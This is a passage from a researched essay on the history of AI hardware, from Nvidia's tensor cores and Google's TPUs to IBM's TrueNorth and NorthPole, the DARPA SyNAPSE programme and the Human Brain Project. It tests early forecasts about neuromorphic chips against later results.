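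LeCun saw this as a major obstacle for analog chips. They need a fixed physical cell for every weight, so they can reuse a circuit only where the network itself reuses a weight, as in ANNA's convolutions. Making a network ten times larger therefore takes ten times as many analog cells. A digital matrix processor can run the larger network with the same arithmetic circuits, using more memory and time. This became very useful as networks grew. Nvidia's latest GPU has 288 GB of memory, enough for about 576 billion 4-bit weights.

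Time-sharing gives a strong reason to doubt the necessity claim, since a machine doesn't need a separate piece of hardware for each synapse. But moving the weights takes energy, so the efficiency claim remains open.

### Tensor cores and Transformers

Nvidia added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, to its GPUs in 2017, starting with the V100. Each tensor core can multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third every clock cycle. Each of the 16 numbers in the result takes four multiplications and four additions, so a tensor core does 64 of each per cycle. *Modeling Deep Learning Accelerator Enabled GPUs* (2018) describes how the chip handles larger matrices by cutting them into blocks. Multiplying two 16×16 matrices takes 64 tensor-core operations.

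The V100's 640 tensor cores could perform up to 125 trillion operations a second. Its ordinary circuits could reach 31.4 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 15.7 trillion with 32-bit ones, according to *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (2018). The tensor cores multiplied 16-bit numbers but could keep the totals in 32 bits, so small contributions didn't get lost in rounding. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) notes that Google's TPU keeps one matrix in place while the other flows through, whereas Nvidia's units move both.

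Also in 2017, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers. Most language systems at the time used recurrent networks, which read text in order, with each step needing the result of the one before. During training, a Transformer can process every token in a passage at once, using the same weights for all of them. A passage of 512 tokens therefore raises arithmetic intensity just as a batch of 512 images does.

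The Transformer's other main operation, attention, lets each token draw information from the others. The network computes two lists of numbers for every token, a query and a key. Multiplying the matrix of queries by the matrix of keys gives a score for each pair of tokens. The network uses these scores to weight each token's contribution to the others, then combines the contributions with another matrix multiplication.

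Writing text is harder to speed up, because the model has to produce one token before it can start on the next. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) explains that arithmetic speed usually limits how fast a model reads a prompt, while memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes the answer. Companies can still process tokens in batches by serving many users at once. But the model also stores keys and other data for each user's conversation, and because every conversation is different, this data has to be read separately for each user, even in a batch.

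### The leading chips of 2026

Nvidia rates its Rubin GPU at a peak of 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, or up to 50 quadrillion when it runs trained models with the help of compression. Google has divided the work between two chips, the TPU 8t for large-scale training and the TPU 8i for running models and for later stages of training (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). The batch sizes in this table are calculated from each chip's published peak speed and memory bandwidth. The calculation uses 8-bit weights for the first TPU and 4-bit weights for the others, and includes only the memory traffic from fetching weights.

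| Chip | Peak operations a second | Memory bandwidth (bytes a second) | Batch needed for full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU (2015) | 92 trillion | 34 billion | 1,350 |
| Rubin | 35,000 trillion | 22,000 billion | 400 |
| TPU 8t | 12,600 trillion | 6,528 billion | 480 |
| TPU 8i | 10,100 trillion | 8,601 billion | 290 |

Rubin does about 380 times as many operations a second as the first TPU, but its memory is about 650 times as fast and its weights are half the size, so it needs a smaller batch. The TPU 8i does fewer operations a second than the 8t but has more bandwidth, which suits generating text. It also has three times as much on-chip memory, which can hold data from users' conversations.

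These chips still depend on batching. Nvidia's specifications for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs imply that each GPU can do about 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. At that speed, the arithmetic for one example in the 4,096×4,096 layer would take about 8 nanoseconds, but fetching the weights from memory would take about 1,500.

Matrix hardware is now a big business. Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in a single quarter, including $20 billion from Vera Rubin, the platform built around the Rubin GPU (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Google introduced four TPU systems in one year for the first time, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*.

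### LeCun's predictions in 2019

People on the winning side also misjudged what hardware AI would use. In his 2019 paper, LeCun said that future networks would need chips that work efficiently on one example at a time, implying "the end of reliance of matrix products as the lowest-level operator". He expected networks to change their structure with each input, use only some of their parts at once, and handle irregular data such as graphs. He thought batching would then stop working well, because it requires many examples to go through the same steps together.

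Some of these changes did arrive. Many large language models now use a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks. But engineers still process tokens in batches by grouping those that need the same expert. Xu and colleagues say that this routing can leave some processors with more work than others, but they still describe matrix multiplication as central. Google's TPU 8t has a separate unit for irregular memory lookups alongside its matrix unit.

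LeCun gave no date, so this prediction hasn't definitely failed, but almost eight years later the leading chips still get most of their speed from matrix multiplication. He was right that hardware should need smaller batches, and chipmakers have moved in that direction. For example, in March 2026 Nvidia added the Groq 3 LPX, a chip designed for fast responses, to its Rubin platform.

LeCun also wrote that "chances are" most of the computation in future systems would still consist of convolutions. This was a natural guess at Facebook, where users uploaded 2 to 3 billion photos a day and each one went through several convolutional networks. But in Google's data centres, convolutional networks had made up only about 5% of the TPUs' work in July 2016, while simpler networks of fully connected layers made up 61%.

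Nvidia now describes Rubin as an engine for "transformer-era AI", and Google says it designed its latest TPUs around large language models, reasoning and simulated worlds. For the large systems at the centre of AI progress, the prediction looks wrong. These descriptions don't measure how much computing convolutions still use, though, and their share may be much higher on phones and cameras.

Transformers could be counted as convolutional, but that would help this prediction only by making the one about matrix products look worse. LeCun noted that a fully connected layer can count as a convolution with a 1×1 grid, and a Transformer applies the same layer to every token, much as a convolution applies the same weights at every position. However, a 1×1 convolution is just a matrix multiplication.

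He did better on how AI would learn. He expected future systems to be much larger and to learn mainly by predicting missing parts of their data. Language models train on text in roughly this way, although he thought video would be the most important data. So a leading researcher can predict the main trend in AI correctly and still be wrong about which operations its hardware will run.

GPUs and TPUs stayed useful despite this mistake because they were not tied to one kind of network. Jouppi and colleagues counted nine papers on neural-network accelerators at a leading computer-architecture conference in 2016, all about convolutional networks. Matrix processors could run both convolutional networks and Transformers, while a chip that could run only convolutions would have become much less useful once Transformers became dominant.

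## IBM's TrueNorth and the SyNAPSE programme

In 2008 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for computers modelled on the brain. It named the programme SyNAPSE, for Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics. DARPA wanted a machine for tasks that it believed nobody knew how to program, whereas Bell Labs had built chips for a neural network that already ran on ordinary processors.

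Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's team, quoted DARPA's call at length in *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program* (2008). DARPA argued that programmable machines were of little use in messy real-world conditions, which required a kind of intelligence that nobody had yet "captured in an algorithmic-computational paradigm". This argument comes close to the necessity claim. DARPA also made an efficiency claim, that these machines were a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems. The upper end of that range matches Mead's 1990 estimate.

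DARPA's main complaint was that people had to write the algorithms, whereas brains pick out the important features of their surroundings by themselves. This was true of most software in 2008, but the hardware wasn't the cause. LeCun's digit-reading network had learned its features from examples about twenty years earlier, and it ran on ordinary processors. A person still has to write the training algorithm, but a network running on a conventional processor can then learn things that nobody programmed.

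### Phases, money and targets

DARPA planned five phases over at least six years, according to Defense One's *DARPA seeks to mimic in silicon the mammalian brain* (2008). Phase 0 would last up to a year and test whether the technology was feasible. If every contractor failed, the programme would end. The last phase was supposed to produce a multi-chip system that could drive a robot and interpret its surroundings about as well as a cat.

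The first contracts gave $6.2 million to HRL Laboratories in Malibu, $4.9 million to IBM and $1.8 million to Hewlett-Packard (HP). By 2014 IBM's share had grown to about $53 million, eWeek reported, and MIT Technology Review described SyNAPSE as a $100 million project.

In *The Brain of a New Machine*, Versace and Chandler (2010) list DARPA's hardware goals. Each square centimetre was to hold a million neurons and 10 billion synapses, the density they give for the human cortex, and use about 100 milliwatts. The whole machine was to use a kilowatt, which at that power density is enough for 10,000 square centimetres, or 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The goals describe something like a human cortex that uses fifty times as much power as a real brain.

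In Nanowerk's *Pioneering research to develop electronics that function like biological brains* (2008), HRL's programme manager, Narayan Srinivasa, gave a smaller target of about 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses for the later phases.

### A five-year forecast

Massimiliano Versace and Ben Chandler of Boston University, who were writing the software for HP's chip, made the boldest forecast to come out of SyNAPSE. They wrote that researchers had suspected for decades that real artificial intelligence "can't be done on traditional hardware". HP's chip would use memristors, tiny devices whose resistance depends on past voltages and persists without power. A memristor can therefore store a connection strength and apply it in the same place, as a synapse does. Versace and Chandler predicted that with such devices, "powerful, brainlike systems will run on cheap and widely available hardware"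 within five years.

A few pages later they retreated to an efficiency claim. They conceded that a true AI could hypothetically run on conventional hardware, but said it would need a massive cluster of GPUs and as much power as a midwestern college town. This fairly described how companies would build AI, though the power estimate may have been low. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) cites projections that a single AI data centre could need a gigawatt or more by 2030.

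The forecast was wrong, because by December 2015 the powerful systems running on cheap, widely available hardware were convolutional networks on graphics cards. Versace and Chandler had also written that the growth in computing power between 1997 and 2007 had not brought AI "the slightest bit closer". Two years after their article, AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with a 1980s method and two gaming cards. The extra computing power did help, but only once researchers ran the right kind of program on it.

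### The "cat brain" dispute

Before it built the chips, IBM simulated large networks of spiking neurons on supercomputers. Modha's group simulated a network half the scale of a mouse's brain in 2007 and one the scale of a rat's later that year. "Please note – it is not a rat brain!" Modha told his readers. In November 2009 the group announced a simulation with a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses and compared it to a cat's cortex.

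The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who was running his own brain simulation, called IBM's simulated cat brain project a "scam" and a "hoax" (Shachtman, 2009, *Darpa's Simulated Cat Brain Project a 'Scam'*). He thought IBM's neurons were far too simple. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes*, Markram hoped to find the roots of brain disorders and eventually engineer consciousness, while SyNAPSE was meant to produce brain-inspired electronics.

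The size of the computer's memory shows how much detail IBM left out. According to a news report copied in *darpa is developing brain control 15* (2012), it had 144 terabytes, which is at most 14 bytes for each of the 10 trillion synapses. That is enough to store a connection strength and a little information about timing, but not the thousands of proteins that Markram considered essential. Markram may have been wrong that a useful machine needs the proteins, but he had good reason to object to the comparison with a cat, because IBM had matched the number of parts and not what a cat can do with them.

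IBM later simulated a network with 100 trillion synapses, which it called human-scale. Modha (2014), in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, reports that the simulation took 96 racks of the Sequoia supercomputer and still ran 1,500 times slower than real time. He estimated that a machine able to run it in real time would need 12 gigawatts, compared with 20 watts for the brain. The 12-gigawatt estimate is for imitating every synapse on a machine designed for other work. A program might get the same result as a brain in another way, which could take much less power.

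### How TrueNorth works

IBM unveiled TrueNorth in August 2014. The chip used no memristors because Modha's team had decided to change the architecture and leave new materials for later. This let Samsung make it with a standard 28-nanometre process. It has 5.4 billion transistors and uses about 70 milliwatts.

Its 4,096 cores each have 256 input lines that cross 256 neurons, with a synapse at every crossing. This comes to about a million neurons and 268 million synapses, which IBM gives as 256 million because it counts in powers of two. Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016), in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, explain what happens in each time step, which usually lasts a thousandth of a second:

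1. Spikes arrive on some of a core's input lines.
2. Every synapse is either on or off. Where a spike meets a synapse that is on, the neuron adds a strength to its running total.
3. The neuron looks up this strength in its own table of four whole numbers, each between −255 and 255. Every input line has a type from 1 to 4, which determines the entry to use.
4. The neuron adds a fixed positive or negative amount, called the leak, and compares the total with its threshold. If the total is high enough, the neuron resets and sends a spike to one input line on one core.

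The small layer from earlier would fit easily. Its three input lines would have types 1, 2 and 3. Neuron A's table would start with 3, 5 and 4, and neuron B's with 1, 4 and 3. But a neuron with 256 inputs has only four strengths to share among them. A neuron also can't send its spikes to several cores at once, so a network that needs this has to use extra neurons to copy them.

Gill Pratt, who managed SyNAPSE by then, explained the reasoning in DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014). Transistors had become so cheap that designers could save energy rather than transistors, by using a very large number of components sparsely and moving data as little as possible. Matrix hardware, by contrast, time-shares fewer arithmetic units and is designed to keep them all busy.

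IBM also wrote a simulator called Compass, which matched the chip spike for spike, so that programmers could start work long before the factory delivered any chips. Compass also undercut the necessity claim, because if an ordinary computer can reproduce every spike, TrueNorth can only do the same computations faster or with less energy.

TrueNorth couldn't learn. Another computer had to work out the setting of every synapse and load it onto the chip. One of IBM's experimental cores from 2011 had adjusted its own synapses according to the timing of spikes, but Modha wrote in 2014 that the team still only envisioned adding this ability to the new design. TrueNorth therefore fell well short of DARPA's call for a machine that would learn from its surroundings without human-derived algorithms.

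HRL's chip, which had only 576 neurons, came closer to that idea. It strengthened connections between neurons that tended to fire at nearly the same time. MIT Technology Review reported that 120 neurons in a simulated version learned to play the video game Pong in about five rounds, with feedback only on whether each shot had succeeded.

### Synaptic operations and FLOPs

IBM rated TrueNorth at 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt. At 0.07 watts, this gives:

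46 billion × 0.07 ≈ 3.2 billion synaptic operations a second

3.2 billion ÷ 256 million ≈ 13 uses of each synapse a second

This is close to Mead's estimate that a real synapse receives about ten pulses a second, and it means that most of TrueNorth's silicon is idle most of the time.

Each operation took about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, twice what Mead had estimated for his own chips in 1990. A chip that runs faster can use less energy per operation, because it spreads its fixed power use over more operations. The reference page *TrueNorth* gives higher figures of 58 billion operations a second and 400 billion operations a second per watt, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation. Even this is 25,000 times Mead's figure for the brain.

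These numbers are hard to compare with those of other chips because a synaptic operation only adds a small whole number to a total, whereas a FLOP multiplies or adds numbers with many digits. If a network represents an input with eight levels by counting spikes, the highest level takes seven spikes, so multiplying by an input at that level takes seven synaptic operations. If the two kinds of operation are counted equally, TrueNorth seems to be three times as efficient as NeuFlow, the FPGA system from LeCun's laboratory, which did about 15 billion ordinary operations per watt in 2010.

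Comparing operation counts can also favour matrix hardware, because its figures usually include multiplications by zero, while TrueNorth performs a synaptic operation only when a spike arrives. If most inputs are zero, a few synaptic operations can replace a large number of FLOPs. There is no fixed conversion rate between the two, because it depends on the network and the numerical precision it needs.

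A fairer test is to run the same task on both machines, to the same accuracy, and compare the energy they use. DARPA reported that TrueNorth used a hundredth of the energy of state-of-the-art conventional systems on pattern-recognition benchmarks, though it didn't name those systems. A hundredfold saving is valuable in a drone, but it is at least 10,000 times smaller than the gap DARPA described in 2008.

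### How the forecasts turned out

IBM met the target of a million neurons on a chip. Modha's team had originally committed to 1,024 cores but raised this to 4,096 in November 2011, so it delivered more cores than it had first promised.

TrueNorth's results on the other density goals were mixed. Modha gives its power density as 20 milliwatts per square centimetre and its total power as 70 to 100 milliwatts, which implies an area of 3.5 to 5 square centimetres.

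| Per square centimetre | DARPA's goal | TrueNorth |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1 million | 200,000 to 290,000 |
| Synapses | 10 billion | 51 to 73 million |
| Power | 100 milliwatts | 20 milliwatts |

TrueNorth used a fifth of the power allowed, but it had about 140 to 200 times fewer synapses than the goal. The goal assumed very dense devices such as memristors, but IBM built each synapse from standard memory. In 2008 Modha told Defense One that nanotechnology could already reproduce some 10 billion synapses per square centimetre in hardware, but it could not do so, at least for SyNAPSE's main chip.

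IBM also planned to put 4,096 TrueNorth chips in a single rack, which would have 4 billion neurons and a trillion synapses and use about 4 kilowatts. The trillion synapses would have met Srinivasa's target for the later phases. Two years later, Modha (2016) described a system built with support from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that had 16 chips, or 1/256 of the planned number. Modha had called the rack an "ambitious goal" and given no date, so it doesn't count as a missed forecast. The team later replaced the plan with a different design.

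The programme also did not announce a robot that understood its surroundings as well as a cat does. When DARPA presented TrueNorth in 2014, it described mobile robots as a possible use. Todd Hylton, the programme manager, had been much more confident in 2011, the year IBM demonstrated cores with 256 neurons. He told R&D World that SyNAPSE had already demonstrated "all the core hardware, architecture, simulation, and evaluation capabilities" for a new generation of intelligent machines.

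Zachary Lemnios, IBM's head of research strategy, made the claim that matters most for AI timelines. He told MIT Technology Review in 2013 that the traditional approach of adding more computing power and stronger algorithms "just doesn't scale, and we're seeing that". His examples were Apple's Siri, which had to send speech to distant servers, and Google's self-driving cars, which relied on preloaded maps.

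Lemnios was wrong about the direction of AI. Today's language models came from more GPUs, larger networks and better training methods, the approach he dismissed. He said the products of his day lacked "computational intelligence", which more computing power and stronger algorithms later supplied. Cost and energy use have risen enormously, but that doesn't vindicate him, because they weren't what he was talking about. He spoke a year after AlexNet, when the evidence against him was already available.

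Other people on the programme made more careful statements, which later events have not contradicted. Pratt told the same magazine that neuromorphic computing was "not mystical or magical" and simply made a different trade-off between energy and performance. In 2008 Modha called spiking computation "a key" to machines with mind-like intelligence, but he warned that the path was long and uncertain and declined to give a date. On the day of TrueNorth's launch, he wrote that "we have not built the brain, or any brain here".

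DARPA itself moved towards Pratt's position. The later *Program Summary* on its website describes SyNAPSE as an effort to develop low-power computers that scale to biological levels, and attributes the limits of current machines to their power use. It no longer mentions an intelligence beyond algorithms.

### Backpropagation on a spiking chip

IBM had fixed TrueNorth's size almost a year before AlexNet. Once deep learning had taken over computer vision, Modha's team needed a way to run convolutional networks on the chip. Backpropagation needs smooth outputs and fine weights, but TrueNorth had one-bit spikes and very coarse weights.

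Esser and colleagues got round both problems by training on GPUs. In their networks, every neuron outputs 1 if its total is zero or more and 0 if it isn't. The true slope of this function is zero everywhere except at the jump, so backpropagation would have nothing to work with. The team substituted an artificial slope, where *r* is the neuron's total after scaling:

slope = max(0, 1 − |*r*|)

A neuron close to its threshold therefore gets a large correction, and one far from it gets none. The slope is used only in training, and on the chip the neuron still either fires or doesn't.

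For each weight, which could be only −1, 0 or 1, the software kept a precise hidden number between −1 and 1. If the hidden number starts at 0.3, the weight is 0. The weight stays at 0 as small corrections raise the hidden number to 0.5 and then 0.58. The weight switches to 1 when the hidden number reaches 0.6, and switches back only if the number falls to 0.4. Hundreds of corrections that are each too small to change the weight can therefore add up and change it.

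TrueNorth does not directly support weights of −1, 0 and +1, so each weight took up two synapses, one worth +1 and the other −1. The software turned both off to get a weight of 0.

Across eight image and sound datasets, the networks came close to the best accuracy of the time. The chip classified between 1,200 and 2,600 frames a second using 25 to 275 milliwatts, or more than 6,000 frames per joule. The team used simulation to test larger networks, which would have needed several chips.

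But little of the original idea was left. Each neuron could fire only once per image, and its total reset to zero before the next image. The timing of spikes carried no information, and nothing accumulated over time. The team had also tried representing numbers by how often a neuron fired, but single spikes gave better accuracy for the same energy. TrueNorth had become an efficient chip for running networks whose neurons had one-bit outputs. These networks were trained by backpropagation on the conventional hardware that TrueNorth was meant to improve on.

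### NorthPole

The team's next chip, NorthPole, which IBM announced in October 2023, dropped spikes. It computes with 8-, 4- or 2-bit integers and 16-bit floating-point numbers, and like TrueNorth it only runs networks trained on other computers. Modha told the journal *PNAS*, in an interview he excerpted on his website in 2025, that his team was "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the architecture.

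NorthPole kept the idea of putting memory beside the arithmetic. It has 256 cores, with 192 MB of memory spread among them and another 32 MB for data entering and leaving. It keeps all of a network's weights on the chip instead of fetching them from outside. Each core can do 2,048 operations per clock cycle at 8-bit precision, according to TweakTown's *IBM unveils NorthPole AI chip is 4000x faster than TrueNorth*. The whole chip can do four times as many per cycle as Google's first TPU.

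With so little memory, a language model has to be spread over many chips. DeBole and colleagues put a model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards in one server. It produced 28,356 tokens a second, with less than a millisecond between tokens for each user, and the cards used 672 watts.

In its announcement of this result, which a commenter called bahmboo quoted in an online discussion, IBM said that NorthPole was 47 times faster than the next most energy-efficient GPU and 73 times more energy-efficient than the GPU with the next lowest delay. The first figure compares NorthPole's speed with that of a GPU chosen for its efficiency, and the second compares its efficiency with that of a GPU chosen for its speed, so they don't show that NorthPole beat any one GPU by both margins.

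In November 2025 DeBole and colleagues described a full rack of 288 cards. It runs three copies of an 8-billion-weight model, each spread over 84 cards, and each user gets a token every 2.8 milliseconds. If every copy serves 28 users, the rack produces about 30,000 tokens a second on 30 kilowatts, or roughly one token per joule. The cards use less than 55 watts each, so together they use at most 16 kilowatts. The ordinary servers around them use the rest, at least 14 kilowatts, so the surrounding hardware limits the system, as the circuit boards did for ANNA at Bell Labs.

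NorthPole has an advantage in speed. The memory on each chip delivers 13 trillion bytes a second, more than half the rate of the memory in Nvidia's far newer Rubin GPU. NorthPole can also work efficiently on one user's token at a time, while GPUs need large batches to be efficient. LeCun had asked for hardware like this in 2019, and IBM built it without spiking neurons.

The drawback is the number of chips needed. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards in 28 servers. At 4 bits each, those weights take up 60 GB, so they would fit in the memory of a single Rubin GPU with more than 200 GB to spare. The GPU would produce each user's tokens more slowly, but a customer could run the model on one processor instead of 440. LeCun had identified the same problem with analog chips.

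IBM therefore aims NorthPole at businesses that can manage with small and medium-sized models, and its team argues that there are many such businesses. Sales have been slow even in this market. In 2014, Modha called TrueNorth ready for commercial use, according to Electronics360's *IBM Seeks Customers For Neural Network Breakthrough*. Eleven years later, DeBole and colleagues still described NorthPole as a research prototype.

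The work has gone furthest in the area Pratt emphasised, military aircraft with little spare power. In June 2026 Modha shared a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory on flight tests of IBM's AI processor. A month later, in a post marking 22 years of the project, he wrote that the US government had given it more than $225 million since 2008. By August he was running a startup.

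## The Human Brain Project and the ten-year brain simulation

Henry Markram, a critic of IBM's simulations, wanted to simulate realistic neurons rather than IBM's enormous networks of simple ones. He directed the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. In his TED talk *A brain in a supercomputer* (2009), he described his mission as building "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He ended by saying "We can do it within 10 years", and promised that if his team succeeded, it would send TED a hologram to talk to the audience.

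That made 2019 the deadline, and nobody met it. In a 2024 review for the European Commission, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues wrote that simulating large brain models cell by cell was still out of reach for most researchers.

### From ion channels to a whole brain

Markram expected an accurate enough copy of the brain's parts to behave like a brain. His group measured the voltage across the membranes of neurons from rat cortex by pressing a microscopic glass tube against each cell. The researchers also copied the neurons' branching shapes in three dimensions. Their software then calculated how the voltage changed as charged particles flowed through ion channels, which are molecular pores in the membrane, using equations that go back to the Cambridge physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley.

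Markram told the TED audience that simulating the cortex took only a handful of these equations and "a very big computer". One neuron needed about the computing power of a laptop, so a cortical column, a cylinder of tissue with about 10,000 neurons, needed 10,000 laptops. IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer could supply that much power. But Markram also said the human cortex has about a million columns, which by the same reckoning would need ten billion laptops. Computing power would have to double every six months to grow a millionfold in ten years.

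Writing in *Scientific American*, Markram (2012) asked for much less. He thought a petaflop machine, which does 10¹⁵ operations a second, could model the 200 million neurons of a rat's brain, and an exaflop machine (10¹⁸) could model the 89 billion of a human one. An exaflop comes to about 11 million operations a second per neuron, far fewer than a laptop does, so he may have had a simulation slower than real time in mind. The article included a chart with these dates:

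| Year | Simulation |
|---|---|
| 2008 | One cortical column (10,000 neurons) |
| 2011 | 100 columns |
| 2014 | Complete rodent brain |
| 2023 | Complete human brain |

He also wrote in the article that scientists could run the first human brain simulations by the end of the decade. He said the main limit would probably be funding.

Critics objected that nobody could measure all of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Markram agreed, but he didn't plan to measure them all. A fetus's brain develops according to rules about which types of cell to make, where to put them and which other cells they may connect to. If researchers could discover those rules, a supercomputer could use them to build a simulated brain.

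This is a reasonable answer for the layout of a newborn's brain, but general rules can't supply the strengths that particular synapses in an adult's brain have acquired through learning. LeCun's digit-reading network had the right layout before training, but it couldn't read anything until backpropagation had set its weights. Markram accepted that his first simulations would not develop as a child does. He planned to connect a finished one to a simulated body and teach it skills, and said that nobody could judge whether it was truly intelligent until it had been taught. So even a simulation delivered on time might not have been able to do much.

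He also conceded that an exaflop machine could not simulate a human brain at the level of molecules. A year later, in MIT Technology Review, he set a standard for simulating a brain that required this detail. The simulation he had promised would not have met that standard even if his team had finished it.

### What Blue Brain built

Markram's group published its main result in October 2015, in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. It was a digital model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons of 207 types. The team generated the wiring with software rather than tracing it from a real piece of tissue. The software placed the neurons in the volume, found where their branches came close together, and formed synapses there until the numbers of synapses matched biological measurements. This produced about 8 million connections with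 37 million synapses.

The method could build a circuit from incomplete data, which was an achievement. When the group applied a simulated electrical pulse to a column in an earlier version, spikes spread between its layers much as they do in slices of living tissue. But Markram's chart showed a simulated whole rodent brain in 2014, and the 2015 reconstruction had about one neuron for every 6,500 in a rat's brain. A human brain has almost 3 million times as many neurons as the reconstruction.

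Other researchers could simulate far more neurons by simplifying them. In 2018, supercomputers could simulate networks of up to a billion neurons, but these simulations represented each neuron as a single voltage with a threshold.

### SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS

The Human Brain Project, which Markram led at first, began in October 2013 with European Union funding. It took over two neuromorphic machines from earlier research programmes, SpiNNaker at the University of Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg. Neither machine was designed to run Markram's detailed neuron models.

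SpiNNaker has up to a million small ARM processor cores running ordinary software. Its brain-like part is the network between them. Each chip has 18 cores, 128 MB of shared memory and a router with links to six neighbouring chips. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, describe how it simulates a network:

1. At each tick of a timer, a core updates the voltages of the neurons it is responsible for.
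2. If a neuron reaches its threshold, the core sends out a small packet containing the neuron's identification number.
3. Routers look up the number in a table and copy the packet towards every core that needs it, much as a nerve fibre branches towards many cells.
4. Each receiving core fetches the list of synapses for that neuron from memory and adds their strengths to the inputs of its own neurons, after the right delays.

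A packet carries no weights or voltages, so it can be very small. Conventional supercomputers are less suited to sending huge numbers of tiny messages to many destinations at once. However, each core in this system is still a von Neumann machine that has to fetch the synapses from memory whenever a spike arrives.

BrainScaleS follows Mead's approach and uses the physics of its circuits to calculate. The voltage on a capacitor represents a neuron's membrane voltage, and real currents raise or lower it. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) explains that the capacitors and transistors respond much faster than living cells, so the machine runs about 10,000 times faster than biology. At that speed, a day of brain activity takes under nine seconds, which would help in studying slow processes such as learning.

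Each BrainScaleS module uses an entire 20-centimetre silicon wafer instead of cutting it into separate chips. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) reports a capacity of about 200,000 neurons and over 43 million synapses per wafer. But each neuron circuit has only 224 inputs. Users can join up to 64 circuits into one neuron with 14,336 inputs, though a wafer fits only 3,072 neurons of that size. The wiring between circuits is also limited. Researchers were still studying this problem in 2026, when *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* examined the connections a network loses when software fits it onto a wafer.

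### The 2014 protest

Many neuroscientists thought the Human Brain Project was heading in the wrong direction. On 7 July 2014, 154 of them sent the European Commission an open letter, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). Later that month, the letter had over 700 signatures from scientists and students, according to Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014).

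The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) criticized the project's "overly narrow approach" and poor governance. The project's latest plan had removed a neuroscience subproject and 18 laboratories with it. The signatories wanted an independent review or, if the Commission couldn't provide one, for the money to go to individual researchers. They would boycott the project's partner programmes if neither happened. Zach Mainen, one of the signatories, said in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the project had no "realistic plan for understanding brain function", contrary to how its leaders had sold it.

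A mediation committee of 27 experts largely agreed. Its March 2015 report recommended that the project reduce its activities, set goals it could achieve in the time available, and return to studying cognition. The project changed its leadership and governance in response. Katrin Amunts, known for detailed maps of the human brain, later became its director. Pipa and colleagues write that the early disputes continued to divide the field.

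The budget was also smaller than the headlines suggested. Bio-IT World reported €1.19 billion over ten years, but according to the open letter, about half of the yearly funding would come mostly from national governments. The project had received €607 million from the European Union by its end in 2023. Lack of money is a weak excuse for missing the date, even though Markram had warned that it could stop the simulation. His 2009 forecast included no budget, and the project's critics doubted the plan itself.

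### A GPU simulates a piece of cortex

SpiNNaker was built to simulate spiking neurons, so this should have been the job on which it beat ordinary hardware. Knight and Nowotny (2018), in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions in Terms of Speed*, tested this with a standard model of the cortex beneath about a square millimetre of its surface. The model has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Each neuron is of the integrate-and-fire kind, but its voltage also leaks back towards a resting level:

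τ d*V*/d*t* = (*V*rest − *V*) + *RI*

Here *V* is the neuron's voltage, *V*rest is the level it returns to without input, *I* is the incoming current, *R* is the membrane's resistance and τ sets how quickly the voltage changes. If τ is 10 milliseconds and there is no input, the voltage moves about 1% of the way back to rest in each 0.1-millisecond time step.

A GPU can update the neurons easily, because they all follow the same equation. Spikes are harder to process, since few neurons fire in any one step. In a group of 10,000 neurons that each fire ten times a second, only about ten fire in a given step. Giving each spike its own thread (a separate stream of calculations) would leave most of the GPU idle. Knight and Nowotny could instead divide the work by synapse, which would use about 1,000 threads if each neuron connects to 1,000 others.

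They compared their results with measurements that van Albada, Rowley and colleagues had made on SpiNNaker and a conventional supercomputer in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (2018). A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse. The last row shows a later result from Rhodes and colleagues.

| Machine | Time to simulate 10 seconds | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
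|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 2018 | 200 seconds | 5.9 |
| Conventional supercomputer | 30 seconds | 5.8 |
| Nvidia V100 GPU | 22 seconds | 0.47 (estimate) |
| Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small GPU system | 250 seconds | 0.30 |
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | 10 seconds | 0.60 to 0.63 |

The V100 was nine times faster than SpiNNaker and used about a twelfth of the energy. Even a cheap gaming card was faster. Setting up the model on SpiNNaker also took about ten hours. Nowotny had originally developed the GPU software, so he had an interest in the result, but the machine's designers were among those who had measured SpiNNaker's performance.

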